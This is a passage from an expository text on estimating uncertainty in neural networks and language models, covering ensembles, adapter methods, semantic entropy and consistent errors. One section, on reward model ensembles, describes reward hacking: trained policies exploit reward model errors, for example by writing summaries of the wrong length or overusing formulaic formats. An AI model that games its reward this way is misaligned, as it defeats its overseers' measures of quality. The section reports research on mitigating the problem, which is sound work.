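Dropout takes less training and memory than an ensemble. At prediction time, however, the ensembles in these studies needed less computation. Ovadia and colleagues used 10 ensemble members against 128 dropout passes, and the depth comparison used 18 against 64. Most of the 128 passes were probably unnecessary, since on CIFAR-10 the gains shrank beyond about five passes. The gains from adding ensemble members also shrank beyond five, although ensembles of up to 50 still improved a little.

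Five dropout passes take as much computation per prediction as an ensemble of five networks, and dropout requires training four fewer networks. With 128 dropout passes and a ten-member ensemble, the ensemble needs less total computation once it has made enough predictions. Each CIFAR-10 network was trained for 200 epochs on 40,000 images, and a training step on one image takes roughly as much computation as three predictions, so training nine extra networks takes about as much as 216 million passes. The ensemble uses 118 fewer passes per image, so it would make up for the extra training after about 1.8 million images.

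Running the passes in parallel shortens the delay without reducing the total computation, and Weiss and Tonella note that a small device may be unable to run them that way. Memory is a minor concern for small networks. Ten copies of the retina network would fit in about 100 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Last-layer dropout adds almost no computation, but on distorted CIFAR-10 pictures its calibration was slightly worse than the plain network's. Temperature scaling, which needs only a single pass, was far better calibrated.

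## Dropout and ensembles applied to language models

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles are hard to apply to large language models. An ensemble needs several trained networks, and few groups can afford to train even one model of this size from scratch. Developers also train many of these models without dropout, and switching off units in such a model may make it stop working. In addition, the measures described so far apply to a single label or number, while a language model's answer is a sequence of tokens.

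### Disagreement over a whole answer

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, extended the entropy split to sequences. A model with weights w generates an answer y one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y | x, w) = P(y₁ | x, w) × P(y₂ | y₁, x, w) × … × P(y_L | y₁ … y_{L−1}, x, w)

Let P̄(y | x) be the average of this probability over M ensemble members. The disagreement is the same difference as before, but each entropy is now a sum over whole answers:

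disagreement = H[P̄(y | x)] − (1/M) Σ H[P(y | x, wₘ)]

Nobody can compute these sums exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, and every member would have to score each one. Researchers instead estimate the sums by averaging over a sample of answers.

The direct estimate requires separate samples from every member, whereas an ensemble in use normally generates its answers from the combined probabilities. Malinin and Gales therefore propose a related measure, *reverse mutual information*, which can reuse those answers. For each answer y sampled from P̄, one computes

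(1/M) Σ ln [P̄(y | x) / P(y | x, wₘ)]

and then averages over the samples. If two members give an answer probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, P̄ is 0.05 and the result is about 0.22. If both give it 0.05, the result is 0. Malinin and Gales also divide by the number of tokens, since long answers would otherwise look more uncertain just for being long.

One study tested ensembles of ten translation models and ensembles of six speech-recognition models, each model trained from a separate random start. Total uncertainty was better at finding poor outputs than disagreement among an ensemble's models. For English-to-German translation, the best measure of total uncertainty scored 45.8% and the best measure of disagreement 28.9%, on a scale where 0% is uninformative and 100% is perfect.

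Disagreement was much better at detecting unfamiliar inputs to the translation models. When the English-to-German models received sentences that were already in German, the models copied them to the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore lower than on English sentences, and its AUROC for telling the two apart was at most 0.41, worse than chance. Reverse mutual information, a measure of disagreement, reached 0.89. By contrast, Abe and colleagues found that disagreement added little for shifted photographs.

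### Adapters instead of copies

With billions of weights, training ten separate models is rarely an option. The cheaper methods start from one pretrained model and vary only the fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a task. They rely on *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

W = W₀ + αBA

Here α is a fixed scaling factor. If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 8, then B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million frozen ones in W₀. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is initially unchanged. The trained pair is called an *adapter*.

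Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained five adapters for the same model, each with its own random initial values for the matrix A and its own ordering of the training examples. For a multiple-choice question, they averaged the five members' probabilities for the answer letters. Their model, LLaMA-13b, takes up 25 GB on disk, and each adapter takes up 30 MB. Five adapters add 150 MB, while an ensemble of five full models would need four extra copies, which add 100 GB.

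The adapters mainly save memory. An ensemble of five still needs five fine-tuning runs, and because the adapters modify attention layers throughout the model, each prediction takes five passes through all 13 billion weights.

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph found that an ensemble of adapters usually had better accuracy and calibration than a single adapter on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout on the adapter's inputs, but with five passes it was only marginally better than the single adapter.

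But the ensemble was still badly overconfident when it had little training data. With 8,741 training questions from CommonsenseQA, it was right 83% of the time and had an ECE of 0.06. With 411 training questions on science and mathematics from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, it was right 41% of the time and had an ECE of 0.40. Very strong weight decay on B reduced the overconfidence but often lowered accuracy somewhat. Combining it with ensembling gave the best log loss.

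The order of the examples contributed more to the ensemble's performance than the random starting values. Fort and colleagues found the reverse for image networks trained from scratch. Stopping training early, or penalising predictions that differed from the pretrained model's, could remove the benefit of ensembling, probably because the members then stayed too similar.

### A bell curve around one adapter

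Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, avoid training several adapters. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, estimates how far the weights of one trained adapter could move without fitting the training data much worse:

1. Train one adapter in the usual way, which gives weights θ\*.
2. Estimate the curvature F, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from θ\*.
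3. Approximate the posterior by a bell curve centred on θ\* with covariance Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹, where λ is the precision of the prior.
4. For a new input, treat the logits as a linear function of the adapter weights. The logits then also follow a bell curve, with covariance JΣJᵀ, where J contains the gradients of the logits.
5. Draw many sets of logits from this curve, apply the softmax to each and average the results.

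With a single weight and λ = 1, a curvature of 99 gives a variance of 0.01, and a curvature of 0 gives a variance of 1. F is a sum over the training examples, so the variance shrinks as data accumulate, unlike with dropout at a fixed rate.

The averaging in the last step lowers confidence. Suppose one of two answers leads by 4 logits, which gives it a softmax probability of 0.98. If the lead has a standard deviation of 4, the averaged probability is about 0.82. The preferred answer stays the same in this example, and accuracy in the experiments barely changed.

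The adapters have about 6 million weights, so the full F would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues approximate it layer by layer with compressed factors. They can choose λ from the training data alone, which helps when there are too few examples to set some aside.

They tested the method on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, against dropout with ten passes and an ensemble of three adapters:

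| | Winogrande-small accuracy | ECE | ARC-Easy accuracy | ECE | OpenBookQA accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 67.4% | 0.312 | 84.7% | 0.134 | 78.7% | 0.161 |
| Dropout | 67.8% | 0.294 | 85.0% | 0.124 | 79.5% | 0.150 |
| Three adapters | 68.0% | 0.247 | 85.8% | 0.099 | 79.3% | 0.133 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 67.3% | 0.021 | 85.1% | 0.054 | 78.9% | 0.064 |

Laplace-LoRA increased memory use by at most about 5% and training time by 2% to 14%, although Yang and colleagues computed the curvature ten times and once would be enough. Prediction also requires the gradients in J, which an ordinary forward pass does not compute.

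Temperature scaling alone can achieve much of Laplace-LoRA's large improvement in ECE. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data to fit a temperature. On Winogrande-small, this cut the single adapter's ECE from 0.308 to 0.128, compared with 0.078 for Laplace-LoRA. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling had the lower ECE, 0.046 against 0.075. Laplace-LoRA had the better log loss on all six datasets, by 0.01 to 0.05. Someone with a few hundred spare labelled questions therefore gains only a little by using Laplace-LoRA instead of temperature scaling.

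### Learning the spread during training

Laplace-LoRA estimates uncertainty after the adapter has been trained. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *BLoB* that this limits the result, and instead learn the uncertainty together with the weights. Their method gives each entry of A a normal distribution with a learned mean and standard deviation. Each training step draws a random A from these distributions, computes the loss and adjusts the means, the standard deviations and B. As in the variational derivation of dropout, a penalty for moving away from the prior keeps the standard deviations from collapsing to zero. To make a prediction, the method draws ten versions of A and averages the resulting probabilities.

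B has no standard deviations. It starts at zero so that fine-tuning begins from the pretrained model, and noise in B would disturb the model's behaviour from the first step. For a square weight matrix, the standard deviations increase the number of trainable values by half, but the total is still small compared with the number of frozen weights. Most of the extra computation comes from running ten passes per prediction instead of one.

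Wang, Shi and colleagues ran their own comparison, also on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights:

| | Winogrande-small accuracy | ECE | ARC-Easy accuracy | ECE | BoolQ accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 69.0% | 0.298 | 85.7% | 0.131 | 86.5% | 0.032 |
| Dropout | 69.5% | 0.280 | 86.2% | 0.122 | 87.3% | 0.035 |
| Three adapters | 69.6% | 0.285 | 84.4% | 0.126 | 87.1% | 0.096 |
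| Laplace-LoRA | 69.2% | 0.042 | 80.1% | 0.333 | 87.0% | 0.013 |
| BLoB, means only | 70.9% | 0.206 | 86.7% | 0.094 | 86.8% | 0.025 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 69.1% | 0.094 | 85.6% | 0.036 | 87.0% | 0.014 |

BLoB is the most consistent of these methods. Even one pass with its mean weights is better calibrated than a single ordinary adapter, so training with noise helps even without sampling weights at prediction time. Under a larger shift, from elementary science questions to college physics, BLoB's ECE was 0.183, compared with 0.139 for Laplace-LoRA and about 0.30 for both dropout and the single adapter.

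Two of the baselines in this table may be unfairly weak. Wang, Shi and colleagues averaged the three adapters' logits, while the standard recipe averages probabilities. If an answer's logit lead over the alternative is 10 in one member and −2 in another, averaging the logits gives the answer a probability of 0.98, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.56. Disagreement between members can therefore lower an ensemble's confidence much less when logits are averaged.

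The Laplace-LoRA result on ARC-Easy also differs greatly from the original, with an ECE of 0.333 instead of 0.054. At 80% accuracy, most of an error that large must be underconfidence. Wang, Shi and colleagues used the same settings across the datasets, except on ARC-Challenge, where they gave Laplace-LoRA its own settings after training failed. The method therefore seems sensitive to its settings, at least in their implementation.

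Both comparisons focus on accuracy, ECE and log loss, so they don't show whether any of these methods is better than a single adapter at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

### Free-form answers and newer models

Most of the evidence for adapters comes from questions with a few permitted answers, each a single token. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph say that their ensembles also apply to open-ended text, but don't test them on it. Wang, Shi and colleagues say that text generation needs further study. For an ensemble or BLoB, one could sample whole answers and have each member score them, as Malinin and Gales did. Laplace-LoRA is harder to extend because it needs gradients for every logit it samples, and free text has tens of thousands of candidate tokens at each step instead of four answer letters.

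The tests of adapter methods above also used models from 2023 or earlier. Work on these methods continues, and *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, includes Laplace-LoRA. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty estimates on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3, using trivia questions, mathematics problems and programming tasks. They classify LoRA ensembles, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB as high-cost and included none of them among the 16 methods in their tests of direct answers, so those tests can't show whether adapters would have done better. They also used DeepSeek-V3 only through its developer's interface, which gives no access to the weights that an adapter would modify.

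### What a shared model hides

All of these adapter methods treat the pretrained weights as certain. Suppose a model learned the wrong date for a treaty in pretraining, and its developers then fine-tune five adapters on chemistry questions. Nothing in those questions corrects the date, so all five ensemble members will probably give the same wrong one. The members disagree mainly about what the fine-tuning data left open. Small random changes to the weights might disturb a weakly learned fact more than a well-learned one, but the Bayesian argument doesn't guarantee this, because it takes the pretrained model as given.

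BLoB restricts the variation further. In each layer, the noise in A reaches the output only through B, so with a rank of 8 the output can vary in at most 8 of 4,096 directions. The later *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds a similar spread to an adapter after training and has the same restriction.

### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models provide a direct test of how much a shared pretrained model matters. A reward model is a network, usually a fine-tuned language model, that scores answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Developers then train another language model, the *policy*, to produce answers that score highly. The policy can raise its score by giving better answers or by exploiting errors in the reward model. Researchers call the second reward hacking or overoptimisation.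 An ensemble of reward models could help if its members disagree about the answers that exploit these errors.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested reward model ensembles with a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It compared three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for variance. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 with all five members, while a flawed one scores 10 with one member and 0 with the rest. The flawed answer has the higher mean, 2 against 1, but the lower minimum, 0 against 1.

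The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation when used to pick the highest-scoring of many generated answers. The mean did overoptimise when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty on how far the policy moved from its starting point.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each five times per task. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, which they could group by shared pretraining.

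Eisenstein and colleagues had to make the ensemble members' scores comparable before combining them. Preference data determine only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to all of one member's scores for a prompt leaves its fit unchanged. The lowest score would then depend on arbitrary offsets. To prevent this, they added a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

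The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one model chose the best of several answers, models from the same pretraining run rated that choice higher than models from different runs. This gap remained at the largest size, 3 billion weights. For summaries and assistant replies, two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Comparing models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model therefore misses some errors that comparing separately pretrained models would reveal.

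Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining also led to better policies than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. But pretraining several models takes the compute that adapters are meant to save. Designs that need less compute share one pretrained model, so their members can't differ in what they learned in pretraining. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers did about as well as three full reward models, again as judged by a gold model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers.

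Even separate pretraining did not eliminate reward hacking. Policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. All members of an ensemble learn from the same preference data, so if longer summaries were usually preferred, every member can learn to reward length. The lowest of five inflated scores is still inflated, and a variance penalty has no effect when the members agree. These shared errors probably explain much of why the results differ from those of Coste and colleagues, since randomly mislabelled pairs affect each member somewhat differently, while a consistent bias in the data shifts all their scores in the same direction.

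## Uncertainty from repeated answers

Asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers does not require access to its weights, unlike adapters and ensembles, so this approach also works with commercial models that provide only answers. If the question has one correct answer and the replies contradict one another, at least one is wrong. Comparing replies can also separate uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the wording, which is not possible with a single answer.

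### The probability of one answer

The simplest signal is the probability of the whole answer, or *sequence probability*, which is the product of its token probabilities. It takes no extra computation, but it falls as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens has a probability of 0.59 and an answer of 20 tokens 0.12. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens L removes the effect, and the result usually appears as *perplexity*:

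perplexity = exp(−(1/L) Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x))

Both answers have a perplexity of 1.11. A perplexity of 2 means that each token is, on average, as uncertain as a coin flip. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) that dividing by length means assuming long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes true. In their tests, dividing by length made a large difference on a dataset with both short and longer answers, and none on trivia questions with answers of a word or two.

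Averaging over tokens can also hide a single doubtful word. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and a date has 0.1, the perplexity is 1.27, about the same as if all ten tokens had 0.79. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) therefore also scored sentences by their least likely token. They found that token probabilities helped identify false sentences in biographies written by GPT-3. Averaged over thresholds, about 83% of the sentences flagged this way were false, compared with 73% of those flagged at random.

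Neither number accounts for different wordings of the same answer. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 40%, "It is Paris" 30% and "Lyon" 30%. The two Paris answers total 70%, but someone who sees only "Paris" and its 40% can't tell how much of the other 60% went to other cities.

### Ten answers from one set of weights

Sampling several answers shows which other answers the model gives probability to. The program uses the same weights for every answer and picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The spread of the answers therefore differs from the disagreement in an ensemble, which comes from members with different weights. If a single model is treated as an ensemble of one, the disagreement term in the entropy split is zero however much the answers vary, and all the entropy counts as "aleatoric". *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language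 Generation* (2024) accordingly treats the entropy of sampled meanings as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

The name is misleading here, because the spread often comes from missing knowledge. A model that was not trained on someone's year of birth may spread its probability over many plausible years, and more training data would fix that. But sampling measures only the uncertainty in one model's output distribution, so no number of samples can show whether a separately trained model would confidently give a different year.

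The spread also depends on the sampling temperature, which divides the logits as T does in temperature scaling. Suppose two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and the entropy falls to 0.32 bits. At 0, the program always takes the most likely token, so there is no spread. In tests on trivia questions, Kuhn and colleagues detected errors best at a temperature of 0.5, since lower temperatures gave too little variety and higher ones gave less accurate answers. An entropy threshold chosen at one temperature is unlikely to suit another.

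### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues proposed *semantic entropy*, the entropy of a model's answers after grouping those with the same meaning:

1. Sample M answers to the question.
2. For two answers, test whether each entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true as well. The test includes the question, because "Paris" alone doesn't state anything.
3. Put the answers in the same group if entailment holds in both directions.
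4. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) log₂ p(group)

Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" four times, "It is Paris" three times and "Lyon" three times. Counting each distinct string separately gives shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and an entropy of 1.57 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and an entropy of 0.88 bits. The difference of 0.69 bits comes entirely from wording. If the model had named Paris every time in ten different wordings, the string entropy would be 3.32 bits and the semantic entropy would be zero.

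This example uses the *discrete* version, which only counts answers. The standard version weights the answers by their token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that the two perform similarly, so the discrete version is useful when a model's token probabilities aren't available. With only ten samples, an alternative answer with a probability of 10% fails to appear about 35% of the time.

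The entailment test needs another model. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small classifier that labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. Its labels matched hand labels 92.7% of the time on trivia answers and 95.5% on answers about a given text. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 instead.

Even a perfect entailment test can put compatible answers in separate groups. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the method formed two groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. A looser test would merge these answers, but it would also merge answers that differ in important details.

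### The results of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of language models with up to 30 billion weights, and took ten samples per question. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Counting the distinct meanings alone gave 0.79. The ten samples contained an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

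The study by Farquhar and colleagues, published in *Nature*, was much broader. They used six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and 400 test questions from each of five datasets covering trivia, Wikipedia, biology, Google searches and simple mathematics. They withheld the texts that accompany some of these questions, because with the texts the models made too few mistakes to study. The AUROCs below are averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset:

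| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), the probability the model gives to its answer being correct after seeing its other samples | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. Most of its advantage over plain entropy comes from grouping answers by meaning, since both methods use the same samples.

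Longer answers have to be split into claims first, because two accurate biographies can mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of those answers and the claim itself, averaged over the questions. These scores had a better AUROC than a version of P(True), although P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy on the remaining claims once more than a fifth had been rejected.

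### Other measures of agreement

*Self-consistency* is the share of samples that give the most common answer, 0.7 in the Paris example. Researchers introduced it in 2022 to improve accuracy by sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. It is easiest to use when the answers are numbers or letters, because a program can compare them without an entailment test. The share does not reflect how the remaining answers split. If seven of ten samples agree, it is 0.7 whether the other three give the same answer or three different ones, but the entropy is 0.88 bits in the first case and 1.36 bits in the second. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) therefore uses the entropy of the final answers.

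Graph-based scores avoid sorting answers into strict groups. They give every pair of answers a similarity g between 0 and 1, often from an entailment classifier, and treat the answers as points in a network joined by links of that strength. The degree score, Deg, is one minus the average similarity:

Deg = 1 − (1/M²) Σ gᵢⱼ

If every similarity is exactly 0 or 1, the Paris example gives 1 − (49 + 9)/100 = 0.42. In the BSkyB example, the year and the full date might get a similarity of 0.6, so the difference between them would raise the uncertainty only a little. A related score, EigV, uses the eigenvalues of the network's matrix to count the distinct meanings, and this count can be fractional.

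*SelfCheckGPT*, the method of Manakul and colleagues, checks one written passage sentence by sentence against other samples. They generated 238 biographies with GPT-3, plus 20 further samples for each, and labelled 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were accurate. They compared five ways to score a sentence:

- its similarity to the closest sentence in each sample;
- whether a question-answering system gives the same answers to questions about the sentence when it reads the samples instead of the original passage;
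- how probable its words are under a simple word-count model built from the samples and the passage;
- the average probability, from an entailment classifier, that a sample contradicts it;
- the share of samples that fail to support it, according to a language model that reads each one.

In the SelfCheckGPT paper, the method detected false sentences considerably better than token probabilities did. Its weakness is that samples may leave out a true fact. If a biography correctly mentions someone's brother and the other 20 don't, a test that looks for support counts against the sentence even though nothing contradicts it. Asking specific questions about each claim, as Farquhar and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

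### Combining agreement with probability

Semantic entropy gives one score to the question, so "Paris" and "Lyon" would get the same 0.88 bits. A user who has received one of these answers wants a score for that answer. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, make this objection and add that a model can give very different probabilities to answers with the same meaning, which makes sums of those probabilities unreliable. Their method multiplies the uncertainty of the answer shown to the user by its average dissimilarity to the samples:

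CoCoA = u(y) × (1/M) Σ (1 − g(y, yᵢ))

u(y) can be the negative log probability of the answer or its perplexity. In the Paris example, with natural logarithms, "Paris" scores 0.92 × 0.3 = 0.27 and "Lyon" scores 1.20 × 0.7 = 0.84, so the method rates "Lyon" as much more uncertain.

Vashurin and colleagues tested it on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) later compared 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. Both studies used the *prediction–rejection ratio*, which measures how much the average quality of the answers improves as one rejects the most uncertain ones. It is 0 for rejecting at random and 1 for rejecting in the best possible order. The table's first three columns are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and the last averages the 2026 study's five models on 539 questions with one correct answer.

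| | Questions, 2025 | Translation, 2025 | Summaries, 2025 | Questions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.395 | 0.376 | 0.464 | 0.580 |
| Perplexity | 0.532 | 0.563 | 0.458 | 0.556 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.397 | 0.411 | 0.194 | 0.589 |
| Deg | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.191 | 0.555 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.484 | 0.607 | 0.484 | 0.596 |
| CoCoA with perplexity | 0.571 | 0.617 | 0.450 | 0.580 |

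CoCoA improves on the probability it starts from in seven of the eight comparisons, though the gains in 2026 are small. The results for semantic entropy do not match the *Nature* study well. On the 2026 questions, semantic entropy is barely better than the probability of a single answer, which needs no sampling, and on summaries it is far worse. Summaries are hard for it because two good summaries of the same article can differ in content and so rarely entail each other.

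The two papers share several researchers, and other groups have reached a different ranking. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods and found that Deg and EigV did best overall, though how well each method worked depended on the task and on how the model generated its answers. No score based on sampling seems to be reliably the best, and sequence probability seems to be a stronger baseline than the early papers suggested.

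### The same wrong answer every time

All these methods treat agreement as a sign of correctness, so a model that gives the same false answer ten times looks certain. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy can't detect such errors. They designed it for *confabulations*, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning another random draw could have produced a different one. Their example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes gets wrong by one letter. A misconception learned from the training data, however, can appear in every draw.

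In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured these consistent errors. They took a model's most likely answer, drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and called an error consistent if all 16 answers were wrong in the same way. They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion weights, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

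The definition depends somewhat on the number of samples. A wrong answer that the model gives with 95% probability appears in all 15 samples about 46% of the time, so taking more samples would reclassify some of the errors. But when the probability is very close to 1, finding a different answer would take an impractical number of samples.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well different signals separate right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two datasets:

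| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token log probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If all consistent errors and 90% of right answers have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The drop in the other rows is more informative because those signals don't depend on agreement between samples. Consistent errors also look more like right answers in the token probabilities and the model's internal state.

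These figures also suggest that semantic entropy will become less useful as models improve. Suppose its AUROC is 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on consistent ones. If a quarter of the errors are consistent, its overall AUROC is about 0.79. If a better model makes fewer inconsistent errors, so that half of its errors are consistent, the overall AUROC drops to about 0.68, even though the method works as well as before on each kind. Ou and colleagues found that larger models had lower uncertainty estimates, as one would expect if inconsistent errors are the ones that disappear.

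Farquhar and colleagues argued that confabulations must be a main category of error, because semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could in principle detect other kinds. This evidence is indirect and depends on the classifier being good. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on questions from the same dataset, and these beat semantic entropy in six of eight tests even on inconsistent errors.

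Consistent errors are more dangerous when a model is trained on the answers it gives most often. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) describes a method that samples several solutions to an unlabelled problem and, if the entropy of the final answers is low, trains the model on the majority answer. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero, so the training reinforces the error.

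A different model can help detect consistent errors by providing information that more samples from the original model would not. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights made consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues had a second model read the answer and added that model's internal state to their classifier, the AUROC on consistent errors rose in every test, for example from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on science questions.

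### What sampling costs

Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, even in parallel. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough, and that semantic entropy benefits more from extra samples than plain entropy does.

Grouping the answers by meaning usually adds little computation. Each new answer is compared with only one member of each existing group, so ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, and only nine if they all mean the same thing. Each comparison runs the entailment classifier twice, once in each direction, for a maximum of 90 runs. The classifier, DeBERTa, is so much smaller than the main model that Kuhn and colleagues found one comparison faster than generating a single token. Using a large language model as the judge, as the *Nature* study did, takes more computation. So does checking long texts. When SelfCheckGPT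 uses a language model to compare each sentence of a biography with each sample, eight sentences and 20 samples require 160 comparisons. To avoid sampling altogether, researchers have trained classifiers that predict semantic entropy from a model's internal state.

### Long chains of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so each sample takes far more computation. The chain also makes the probability of the final answer harder to interpret. Once the chain reaches the result 42, the model will give "42" a high probability whether or not the chain contains a mistake. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning made models that handle both images and text overconfident and made their token probabilities a less reliable sign of uncertainty.

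Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested self-consistency on three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, across 17 tasks. Each reasoning chain could run to 60,000 tokens, so eight samples for one question could take 480,000 tokens. They also asked the models to state a confidence with each answer, and averaged this confidence over the samples that gave the majority answer. Their combined score is the plain average of this confidence and self-consistency.

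| AUROC | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

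With two samples, self-consistency can take only two values, because the answers either agree or disagree. An AUROC of 0.633 means pairs of samples agreed about 27 percentage points more often when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Adding the stated confidence breaks many of the ties, which probably explains much of why two samples with both signals beat eight samples with either signal alone. A second sample is worthwhile for someone paying for long chains, but an eighth adds little.

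Some results differed greatly from the averages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, self-consistency for Qwen3 rose only from 0.570 with two samples to 0.597 with eight, while its stated confidence reached 0.777. One would expect this if many of the model's mistakes were consistent errors, although Del and colleagues didn't test that explanation. With eight samples, self-consistency did better on law questions, averaging 0.668 compared with 0.594 for stated confidence.

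Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b with long and short reasoning on the same total number of tokens. Self-consistency was much weaker with long reasoning. One possible reason is that a long chain already tries and rejects several answers, which settles some of the doubt that would otherwise appear as disagreement between samples. Short chains also allow more samples for the same number of tokens, which may explain part of the gap.

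## Asking a language model whether its answer is true

Methods that compare a model's answers cannot catch an error that appears in every answer. A more direct approach is to show the model one of its answers and ask whether it is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, developed this approach in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They used the name P(True) for the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct.

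Kadavath and colleagues used four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion weights, all pretrained on 850 billion tokens. Except in one short experiment, the models had no further training. Chat assistants have had a lot of further training, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that their methods may work less well on such models.

### Lettered options and "none of the above"

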